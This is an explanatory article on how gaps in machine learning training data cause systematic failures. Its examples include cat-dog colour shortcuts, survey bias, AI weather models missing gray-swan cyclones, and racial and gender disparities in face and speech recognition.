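# Gaps in machine learning training data: how they cause systematic failures, and whether people must choose the data and the goal

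## Training data and the kinds of gap it can have

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, a programmer gathers messages that people have labeled as spam or legitimate, then runs a procedure that adjusts a large mathematical formula until its outputs match those labels. The adjusted formula is the model, and the examples are its training data. Face recognition, modern weather forecasting, Go-playing programs, driverless cars and the language models behind chatbots all use some version of this procedure.

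The behavior of such a system therefore depends on which examples it was trained on. A data gap is a kind of case that occurs in use but is absent, rare or misrepresented in the training data. A model tends to fail on such cases in the same way each time, often with no sign of uncertainty in its output.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a house with three bedrooms and two bathrooms that is 15 years old and has a price of $345,000. The first three facts are features, and the price is the label, meaning the answer the model should learn to give. During training, the model predicts a price for each house, a formula called the loss function measures how far that prediction is from the label, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. A language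 model is trained in much the same way, except that its labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next word, and the label is the word that actually came next.

Training adjusts a model only to raise or lower a number called the objective. If a difference between houses never affects the loss on the training examples, nothing in training pushes the model to represent it.

A small loss on the training examples could just mean that the model has memorised them, so developers also test it on held-out data. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual routine, in which developers split the dataset before training, fit the model on one part, and leave the other part alone until the end. Accuracy on the held-out part shows how well the model performs on new examples from the same source, but not on examples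 from elsewhere. It is also an average, so it can be high even when the model has a high group error, which is the error rate on one particular kind of case or person.

In Google's definition of machine learning, a trained model can make useful predictions on new data "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data. The training distribution is the mix of cases the model learned from, and the deployment distribution is the mix it is used on. Suresh and Guttag point out that nothing guarantees the two match. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out of distribution.

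### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap occurs when the training data has no examples of some kind of case. If a company collects health data through a smartphone app, the data includes nothing from people who don't own a smartphone, and these people are disproportionately old or poor.

Other cases appear in the training data but are rare. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers have long used to train image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India. They add that careful sampling does not solve this problem. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly representative sample gives it 5% of the examples, and the model will probably still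 perform worse on that group.

A third kind of gap is harder to spot because each feature is common in the data and only some combinations are missing. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. In it, someone trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Noses and whiskers would separate the animals, but colour also separates them perfectly in these pictures, so using colour is enough to bring the loss down. The classifier then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

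Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained a network to tell dogs from cats using only photographs of dark dogs and light cats. It scored 92.75% on test photographs with the same colouring, 70.93% on the ordinary mix of colours, and 48.45%, about chance, on light dogs and dark cats. A network that used only colour would have scored close to zero on that last set, so this one must also have made some use of the animals' shape. The same kind of network, trained on the ordinary mix, scored near 90% on all three sets.

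A model can do much better when a kind of example is rare in its training data than when it is absent. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) also used cats and dogs, and kept the training set at 2,469 pictures while varying the animals' colours. With only light dogs and dark cats, a plain network reached 62.7% accuracy on a balanced test. When a tenth of the animals, roughly 250 pictures, had the opposite colouring, accuracy rose to 80.0%. An even split raised it to 85.9%. The first 250 or so exceptions therefore added about 17 percentage points, and all the rest added only about six more. This is one small dataset, and the size of the gains will differ elsewhere.

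Misleading combinations also arise unintentionally. Reimers and colleagues mention that dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion when they suspect cancer, so a classifier can learn to recognize the scale instead of the lesion. Communications of the ACM reported that ImageNet's pictures of crabs often show them on dinner plates rather than in their natural habitat.

In the last kind of gap, called selective labels, some examples have all their features but no label because of an earlier decision. A hospital may hold records on thousands of patients but know who had a certain disease only among those a doctor thought ill enough to send for screening.

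### Random error and systematic error

It is natural to hope that a bigger dataset will close these gaps. Whether it does depends on the type of error.

Random error comes from chance in which examples end up in the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows because errors in opposite directions offset each other, and quadrupling the data halves it. Systematic error comes from the sampling method and pushes the result in the same direction every time. Suppose that half of a population is vaccinated and that vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer a survey. About two thirds of the answers will come from vaccinated people. Increasing the number of answers from 900 to 9 million will narrow the margin of error, but the estimated vaccination rate will still be about two thirds.

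Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. One survey recruited among Facebook's active users and received about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021, its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed a panel of about 1,000 people whom it had recruited by post, supplying some of them with tablets and internet access. Its estimate was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was about as informative as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

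Their analysis rests on an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the spread of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between having the trait and ending up in the sample. If the population is 250 million, the sample is 250,000 and half the people have the trait, then σ is 0.5 and the last two factors multiply to about 16. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore produces an error of about 16 percentage points, whereas a random sample of the same size would typically be off by a tenth of a point. Recruiting more people through the same channel makes the middle factor smaller, but ρ grows enough to offset this, so the error stays the same.

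The people who designed and ran the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that it overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. But they objected that the framework leaves out sources of survey error other than biased sampling, and that no single number can determine whether a survey suits every purpose. The second objection also applies to training data, since a dataset that lacks some cases may work well where those cases never come up.

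Image models show the same pattern. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as shape and colour, while showing each shape in only one colour. Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy was 60–80% lower on new pairings than on familiar ones. Showing more of the possible pairings did help. When the training data included more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

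Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, traced a systematic error to what people leave out of photo captions. People omit whatever seems obvious or irrelevant, such as how many cats there are, which animal is on the left, or what is not in the picture. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images with captions, actually describe a spatial relation. Larger models and more such captions did not clearly improve answers to spatial or before-and-after questions, barely helped with negation, and improved counting only slowly. Changing the instructions to caption writers had much more effect on the data. For the same 100 photographs, a standard instruction produced 2 captions with a negation, while one that asked for negations produced 52. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and several commercial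 ones already scored above 90% on spatial questions. Their makers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether better-chosen captions were the reason.

Adding data of a *different* kind can therefore remove a systematic error if missing examples caused it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this condition with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it underrates women. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the ratings in the new examples have the same bias.

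### Blind spots and unknown unknowns

A blind spot is a describable kind of input on which a model fails repeatedly. For its experiments with artificial images, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a blind spot by a list of attributes, and an image belongs to it only if it has every attribute on the list. For the pet classifier, the two attributes would be that the animal is a dog and that its fur is white.

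An unknown unknown is a single input on which the model is wrong but reports high confidence. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, usually between 0 and 1. Lakkaraju and colleagues contrast these errors with known unknowns, where the model is wrong but its score is low. A clinic can catch many known unknowns by sending every low-scoring scan to a specialist, but this check misses the confident mistakes. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes confident mistakes as especially harmful because people take few precautions against them.

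Blind spots and unknown unknowns overlap but are not the same. If a model fails on a whole category but reports low confidence, it has a blind spot without unknown unknowns. When bias in the training data causes the errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues expect the confident ones to cluster rather than scatter at random, and methods for finding them rely on this. The cluster may not match the category people would guess. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes another pet experiment, in which all the training cats had light fur. The dogs that the model confidently called cats generally had light fur or stood against a light background, so "white dogs" would have been too narrow a description.

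### Where someone chooses

Each of these gaps results from a decision, although often nobody thought of it as one. Someone chooses which website to copy, which hospital to ask, or what to tell the caption writers. Caption writers for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, were instructed not to describe what might have happened before or after the scene, and Kamath and colleagues found almost no such descriptions in its captions. Someone also chooses what to discard. Raw collections contain duplicates, spam and errors, and any rule that removes them can remove other things too. Data selection consists of collecting, keeping, removing and weighting examples.

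Goal specification, a separate choice, means deciding what a system should predict or achieve and writing that down as an objective. People often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Suresh and Guttag's examples include arrests in place of crimes. Goal specification also covers small settings such as thresholds. A spam filter may put the chance of spam at 72%, but a person still has to decide how high that number must be before the filter removes the message.

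Finally, someone chooses the test data. Reimers and colleagues note that most datasets have the same bias in their training and test portions, because one process gathered both. A gap in the collected data is then present in the test data too, so testing does not reveal the failures the gap causes.

Software already makes some of these choices. In *CuratorMAS* (2026), a user states a request, and a group of AI agents measures the quality of a dataset, writes filtering rules to suit the request and deletes whatever the rules flag. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of models for data in tables, describes a less successful attempt to automate the selection of datasets. Most of the selection criteria depended on background information that nobody had written down. When the researchers asked AI agents to supply it, the agents made things up and judged badly, so the researchers made the decisions by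 discussion among themselves. They still expect good automated curation once people have documented enough datasets for software to work from.

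## What a model does where it has no data

The number that training lowers is an average over all the examples, so each kind of case affects it only in proportion to how common it is. If a dataset divides into groups, then

average error = sum over all groups of (group share × group error)

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data, and the model gets 60% of that group's cases wrong and 2% of all others. Its average error is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.6%, which looks fine. If the group makes up 20% of cases once the model is in use, the average error becomes 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 2%, or 13.6%, although the model hasn't changed.

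The same calculation shows why training neglects the group. Getting all its cases right would lower the average error by 0.6 percentage points, and cutting the error on everything else from 2% to 1.4% would lower it by almost as much. If a model can't do both, the second is often easier, since there are 99 times as many examples to learn from.

Weather forecasting has groups this small. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* If a model's error were twice as large inside cyclones as elsewhere, its global average error would be only half a percent higher than if the two were equal. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They gave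 this small effect on the average as a reason to expect poor forecasts of rare events, because training on mean squared error rewards overall skill.

A group that is missing from the training data adds nothing to the training error, so the error is the same whether the model would get all of those cases right or all of them wrong. The model's output for those cases depends on what it learned from other cases, the design of the network and the random initial values of its weights.

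### Reweighting and its limit

Developers who know the deployment distribution can correct the shares. In importance weighting, they multiply the loss on each example x by

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

which is the probability of that kind of example in use, divided by its probability in the training data. In the case above, each example from the rare group gets a weight of 20% / 1% = 20, and every other example gets 80% / 99%, or about 0.81. The weighted training error is then 13.6%, the same as the error in use, so training now works on the right number.

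This weighting makes the training data less informative. If there are 10,000 training examples, only 100 belong to the rare group, and each now counts twenty times, including any with a wrong label. A standard formula divides the number of examples by the average squared weight. Here it gives about 2,150, so the weighted data is roughly as informative as 2,150 unweighted examples. If the group's share were 0.1%, there would be ten examples, each with a weight of 200. If its share were zero, the weight would be 20% / 0, which is undefined. Using a very large number instead would not help, because there would be no examples to apply it to.

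Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for storms in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Weighting can help a model learn rare events that are in the training set, but not events that are missing from it. Learning those requires either other data or an assumption about how the pattern continues.

Weather researchers have tried both. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses quick AI forecasts to steer a slower physics-based simulator toward rare heat waves, producing examples of them with up to about 100 times less computation. The method in Chang and Sapsis's *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) needs no extreme events in the data, but it forces the model to match statistics of extremes that the researchers obtained some other way. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme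 Value Theory* (2026) covers methods that assume a simple mathematical form for the relationships among extreme values. If the assumption is wrong, the model's extremes will be wrong too, and researchers can't detect the error from the training data.

### Shortcuts and misplaced confidence

A model gives an answer even where no training example constrained it, usually by applying a rule that worked elsewhere. This is called shortcut learning when the rule works on the training distribution but relies on something that doesn't hold outside it. For example, the classifiers that used fur colour to tell cats from dogs had training labels that colour fitted as well as shape did.

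The rule the network learns then depends on how training proceeds. Detecting colour takes little more than averaging some pixels, so a network tends to learn it early. Once the network has used colour to bring the loss close to zero, further training does little to make it learn shape.

A shortcut may even beat a more principled method while it holds. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues describe how, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models didn't reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. The researchers who studied this case speculated that the models had learned how fast fronts typically move. That would have helped with the timing, and it might also explain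 why the forecasts missed the unusual temperature contrast.

Confidence scores give little protection on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats by weight alone. It computes a score s = (weight in kg − 8) / 2 and converts this to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−s) that the animal is a dog. At 12 kg the confidence is 88%, and at 20 kg it is 99.8%. A 500 kg horse has a score of 246, so the classifier labels it a dog with almost exactly 100% confidence. The score depends on how far the animal's weight is from the 8 kg boundary between cats and dogs, and the formula doesn't account for how far it is from any training example.

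Many neural networks are made up of pieces, each a straight-line function like this score. Far enough from the data, their scores also keep growing in almost every direction, and their confidence approaches 100%. Training doesn't correct this because the loss compares confidence with labels only at the training examples.

A common safeguard is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works only if the copies make different errors.

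### Removing the strong storms

Traditional weather models compute forecasts from the equations of physics. AI weather models learn from past weather, and since 2022 they have come to match or beat the physics-based models on most average scores. Most AI models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines observations with a physics-based model.

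Some storms, which researchers call gray swans, are physically possible but so rare that the training data contains none as strong. A model might still forecast one correctly if it had learned from weaker storms how wind, pressure and moisture affect each other. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the strong storms from the training data.

The researchers used FourCastNet, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It takes 20 variables describing the atmosphere, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats the step on its own output. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They counted a tropical storm as roughly Category 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale if this pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), and as Category 5 if it was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They then prepared five versions of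 the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

| Version | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthen, though somewhat too little |
| Random removal | 25% of the samples, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as Full |
| No strong storms | Every sample with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also 25% | Stall or weaken |
| No strong western Pacific storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, better than with no strong storms at all, but worse than Full |
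| No strong North Atlantic storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | The same pattern in the North Atlantic |

The random removal is the control. It leaves exactly as much data as removing all the strong storms does, so a difference between those two versions can't come from the amount of data. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 models. Each model took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 by the ERA5 threshold, running each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

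One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. With the full data or the random removal, almost all the forecasts took Lee below 970 hPa, about a day late. Without strong storms in training, all 255 forecasts from five separately trained models had Lee weakening from the start. It then strengthened very slowly and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In ERA5, it reached about 960 hPa. Comparing the five models would have given no warning, because they all made the same error. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write in SIAM News that the model "reverts to its learned distribution to confidently predict mild conditions".

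Results for all 20 storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. The predicted storms then strengthened much more slowly near the threshold, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, with a strong storm already in the input, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

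The models trained without the strong storms otherwise scored about as well as those trained on the full data, including on global and tropical weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. Someone comparing the models on standard scores could not have told which ones had the gap in their training data.

The models trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested in that basin, and for many of them predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on three of the 13 storms there. Sun and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the rest because it had fewer intense storms to learn from.

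The training data had plenty of strong storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but they didn't help the model. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. In the tropics, very low pressure reliably comes with strong winds, but at higher latitudes the link is much weaker. So the data lacked examples of low pressure together with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

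Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the physics. In real cyclones, wind speed and pressure satisfy a relation called gradient-wind balance. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this relation, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The full version therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing the balance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the version trained without strong storms failed mainly because it had no comparable examples.

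The experiment tested one model, which was no longer among the newest, on one kind of weather. The researchers expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but allow that some extremes may be learnable from milder cases. Messori and colleagues cite a consistent earlier result from a 2019 study of a much simpler system, the three Lorenz equations, which produce chaotic motion. A neural network reproduced that motion almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it, but did very poorly on any part removed from the data.

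A model can also overshoot instead of falling back toward familiar values. The generative rainfall model in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) occasionally produces excessively large events, beyond anything in its training data. The model in *An actively trained neural operator for near-explicit atmospheric chemistry* (2026) handled 25 new chemical mixtures well as long as physical conditions stayed within the training range. But in ten scenarios that pushed one condition to an extreme, it got the direction of the change in ozone right in five.

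### Record-breaking weather and newer models

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km square around the city, where the highest value in the training period was 33 mm. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with the same mechanism and as much rain or more. They argue that GraphCast learned from those storms, which they call translocation, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker local ones. They lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast without the other storms, so their explanation is plausible but not proven, though it fits the transfer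 between ocean basins.

A local record is therefore not always a gap in the training data, which matters for the larger studies of records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind at a point on the map exceeded the 1979–2017 record for that month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast across all cases, but the physics-based forecast was better on the records at nearly every lead time. The more an event exceeded the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short of it, as if a soft cap held them near the old record. The models also tended to err on the same events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

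Two groups disputed this in October 2026, partly on statistical grounds. The AI models in that study each give a single forecast, and training on squared error makes that forecast an estimate of the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. On the rare days above a record of 40 °C, the temperature averages about 40.4 °C, so the forecast looks 2.4 degrees too low. On days above 41 °C, it looks 3.3 degrees too low. The shortfall grows as the record gets higher, even though no other single forecast would have been better. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by their outcome causes this problem, so they also compared the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. The physics-based model still did better.

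The alternative is to test ensembles, which give a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of Google DeepMind's ensemble models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of heat records, meaning that the record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17% and GenCast 11–21%. The AI models' advantage was smaller when measured against 5,778 weather stations, where they missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but it still did worse on scores that also count false alarms.

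*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four AI weather ensembles predicted when conditions in 2022 would break records from 1979 to 2021. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting record heat two days ahead. With the threshold set two standard deviations beyond the record, their advantage rose to 55–62%. The AI ensembles also did well for cold, but for wind one of the four was clearly worse than the physics-based ensemble.

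That growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases over land went that far past the record. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained a lot by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. For extreme cold, however, all four AI models had smaller errors than the ensemble on the events that occurred.

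The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and about 796,000 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,000 were in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of the earlier comparison for 2020 and found that the ranking for temperature could reverse when they switched between the two datasets. For wind, the physics-based forecast still had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset.

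These studies weaken the general claim that AI models fail once the weather passes a local record. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because neither group removed anything from the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in the world, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. Neither study settles how AI models would handle unprecedented cyclones or rainfall.

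Newer models have improved unevenly at predicting cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. In 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But both it and GenCast made the strongest winds too weak, even though both had received further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, where cyclones are stronger than in ERA5. Their storms still resembled those in ERA5, which contains cyclones but understates their winds. This may partly explain why the models' winds were too weak.

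Google DeepMind also has a dedicated hurricane model. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, forecast models gave different paths a week ahead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the storm's path and its Category 5 strength. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Category 5 hurricanes are rare in the historical record but not absent from it, so the Melissa forecast shows that a model can do well on a type of storm with very few past examples, but not how it would do if those examples were missing.

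A model that generates storms instead of forecasting the weather comes closest to successful extrapolation. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas. Before training, they removed the 96 stretches of data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each removed storm and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity, and this share didn't fall steadily as storms became more severe. From one hour of Harvey's rain, the model generated storms lasting 32 to 96 hours; the real storm lasted at least 71.

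Unlike FourCastNet, StormGen also had the help of a setting that called for an extreme storm. The researchers derived this setting from the training data, so it specified the kind of storm to generate but contained no information about the particular storm. A flood planner who wants examples of what could happen can choose the same setting, but a forecaster can't, because the forecaster doesn't yet know whether the storm will become extreme.

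## People under-represented in the data: faces, skin and speech

Large datasets about people usually begin as convenience samples, made up of whichever photographs, recordings or records are easiest to get, and these show some kinds of people far more often than others. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test for face recognition, consists of celebrity photographs, and one estimate put it at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that face detectors can narrow a collection further. Builders of large face datasets usually run a detector over a bigger stock of images and keep the faces it finds, which leaves out people whose faces it tends to miss. The US government built its IJB-A dataset without face detectors and aimed for geographic diversity, but 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

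### How a group's error depends on its sample size

A group's share of the training data determines how much its errors count in the average. To predict the error itself, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, used a formula based on the number of examples:

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks only when the group's own sample grows, while the second shrinks when data from any group is added. δ stays the same regardless of the amount of data. The researchers estimated the other constants for each group by training many models on subsets of different sizes.

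One of their datasets, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions that a model must sort into malignant and benign. They compared patients aged 55 and over with younger ones. Their error measure is the chance that the model rates a random benign lesion as more suspicious than a random malignant one. For the older patients, σ was 0.61 and p was 0.20, with τ and δ close to zero. With 1,000 images of older patients, the predicted error is therefore 0.61² × 1,000^(−0.20), or 9.3%. For the younger patients, σ was 0.26, p was 0.13, τ was 0.61 and q was 0.30. Putting different sample sizes into the formula gives these predictions:

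| Images of older patients | Images of younger patients | Error, older | Error, younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.1% |

Another 1,000 images of younger patients would do nothing for the older ones, while another 1,000 of older patients would help both groups.

The formula also gives a reason not to match the training data to the population's proportions. If the constants are the same for every group, *average* error is lowest when small groups have more than their population share, because their error falls fastest with each added example. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data.

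These numbers are rough because quite different constants can fit the same results. Rolf and colleagues tried using a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the best mix of two genres for a dataset eight times as large. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### When more data helps

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample rather than another, and more examples reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of prejudice, is the error that remains because the type of model is too simple, as when a straight line has to fit a curve, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make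 with the available features. If two groups differ in noise, more examples with the same features won't close the gap, so developers have to measure something new about people.

Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on census data to predict who earned over $50,000 missed more high-earning women than men. The gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. For a model that predicted book ratings from reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could remove the gap entirely.

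A small group doesn't always have a high error. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the patients, compared with 70.8% for white patients.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. They trained models on a random part of a dataset and then trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same at every share. On skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the further training included none from that source. A group's initial rarity or error didn't reliably predict whether a larger share would help it. The distance between groups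 in the model's internal representations was a better predictor, since examples from one group help another more when the model represents them similarly. But the first round of training had sampled from all the groups, so these results don't show that a model needs no examples from a group.

Neither of these skin experiments compared skin colours. Buolamwini and Gebru note that nobody can measure how well a skin-cancer detector works on different skin types unless the dataset records skin type.

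Missing training examples are a likely cause of a large racial gap in speech recognition accuracy. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. A gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not fully explain it. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

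### Gender Shades and the 2019 NIST study

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers, which label a face as female or male, in 2017. Existing test sets contained few women with darker skin, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker. The classifiers mislabelled these shares of each group:

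| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people but accounted for at least 61% of each classifier's errors. Only IBM's classifier reported confidence scores, which were near 1 for people with lighter skin and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so the scores gave some warning of its errors.

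Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin colours varied most. The classifiers still mislabelled 24–36% of darker-skinned women there, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

The three companies didn't disclose their training data, so the study measured the disparity without establishing its cause. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour might be only part of the cause, and that the training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender. Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data from the groups with high error rates. This reduced the errors and often also raised overall accuracy.

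Gender classification is a different task from face recognition, which compares faces to establish identity. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, published a much larger study, of 189 face recognition algorithms and 18 million photographs. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm wrongly matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. It was generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, according to the NIST summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

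### Current face recognition tests

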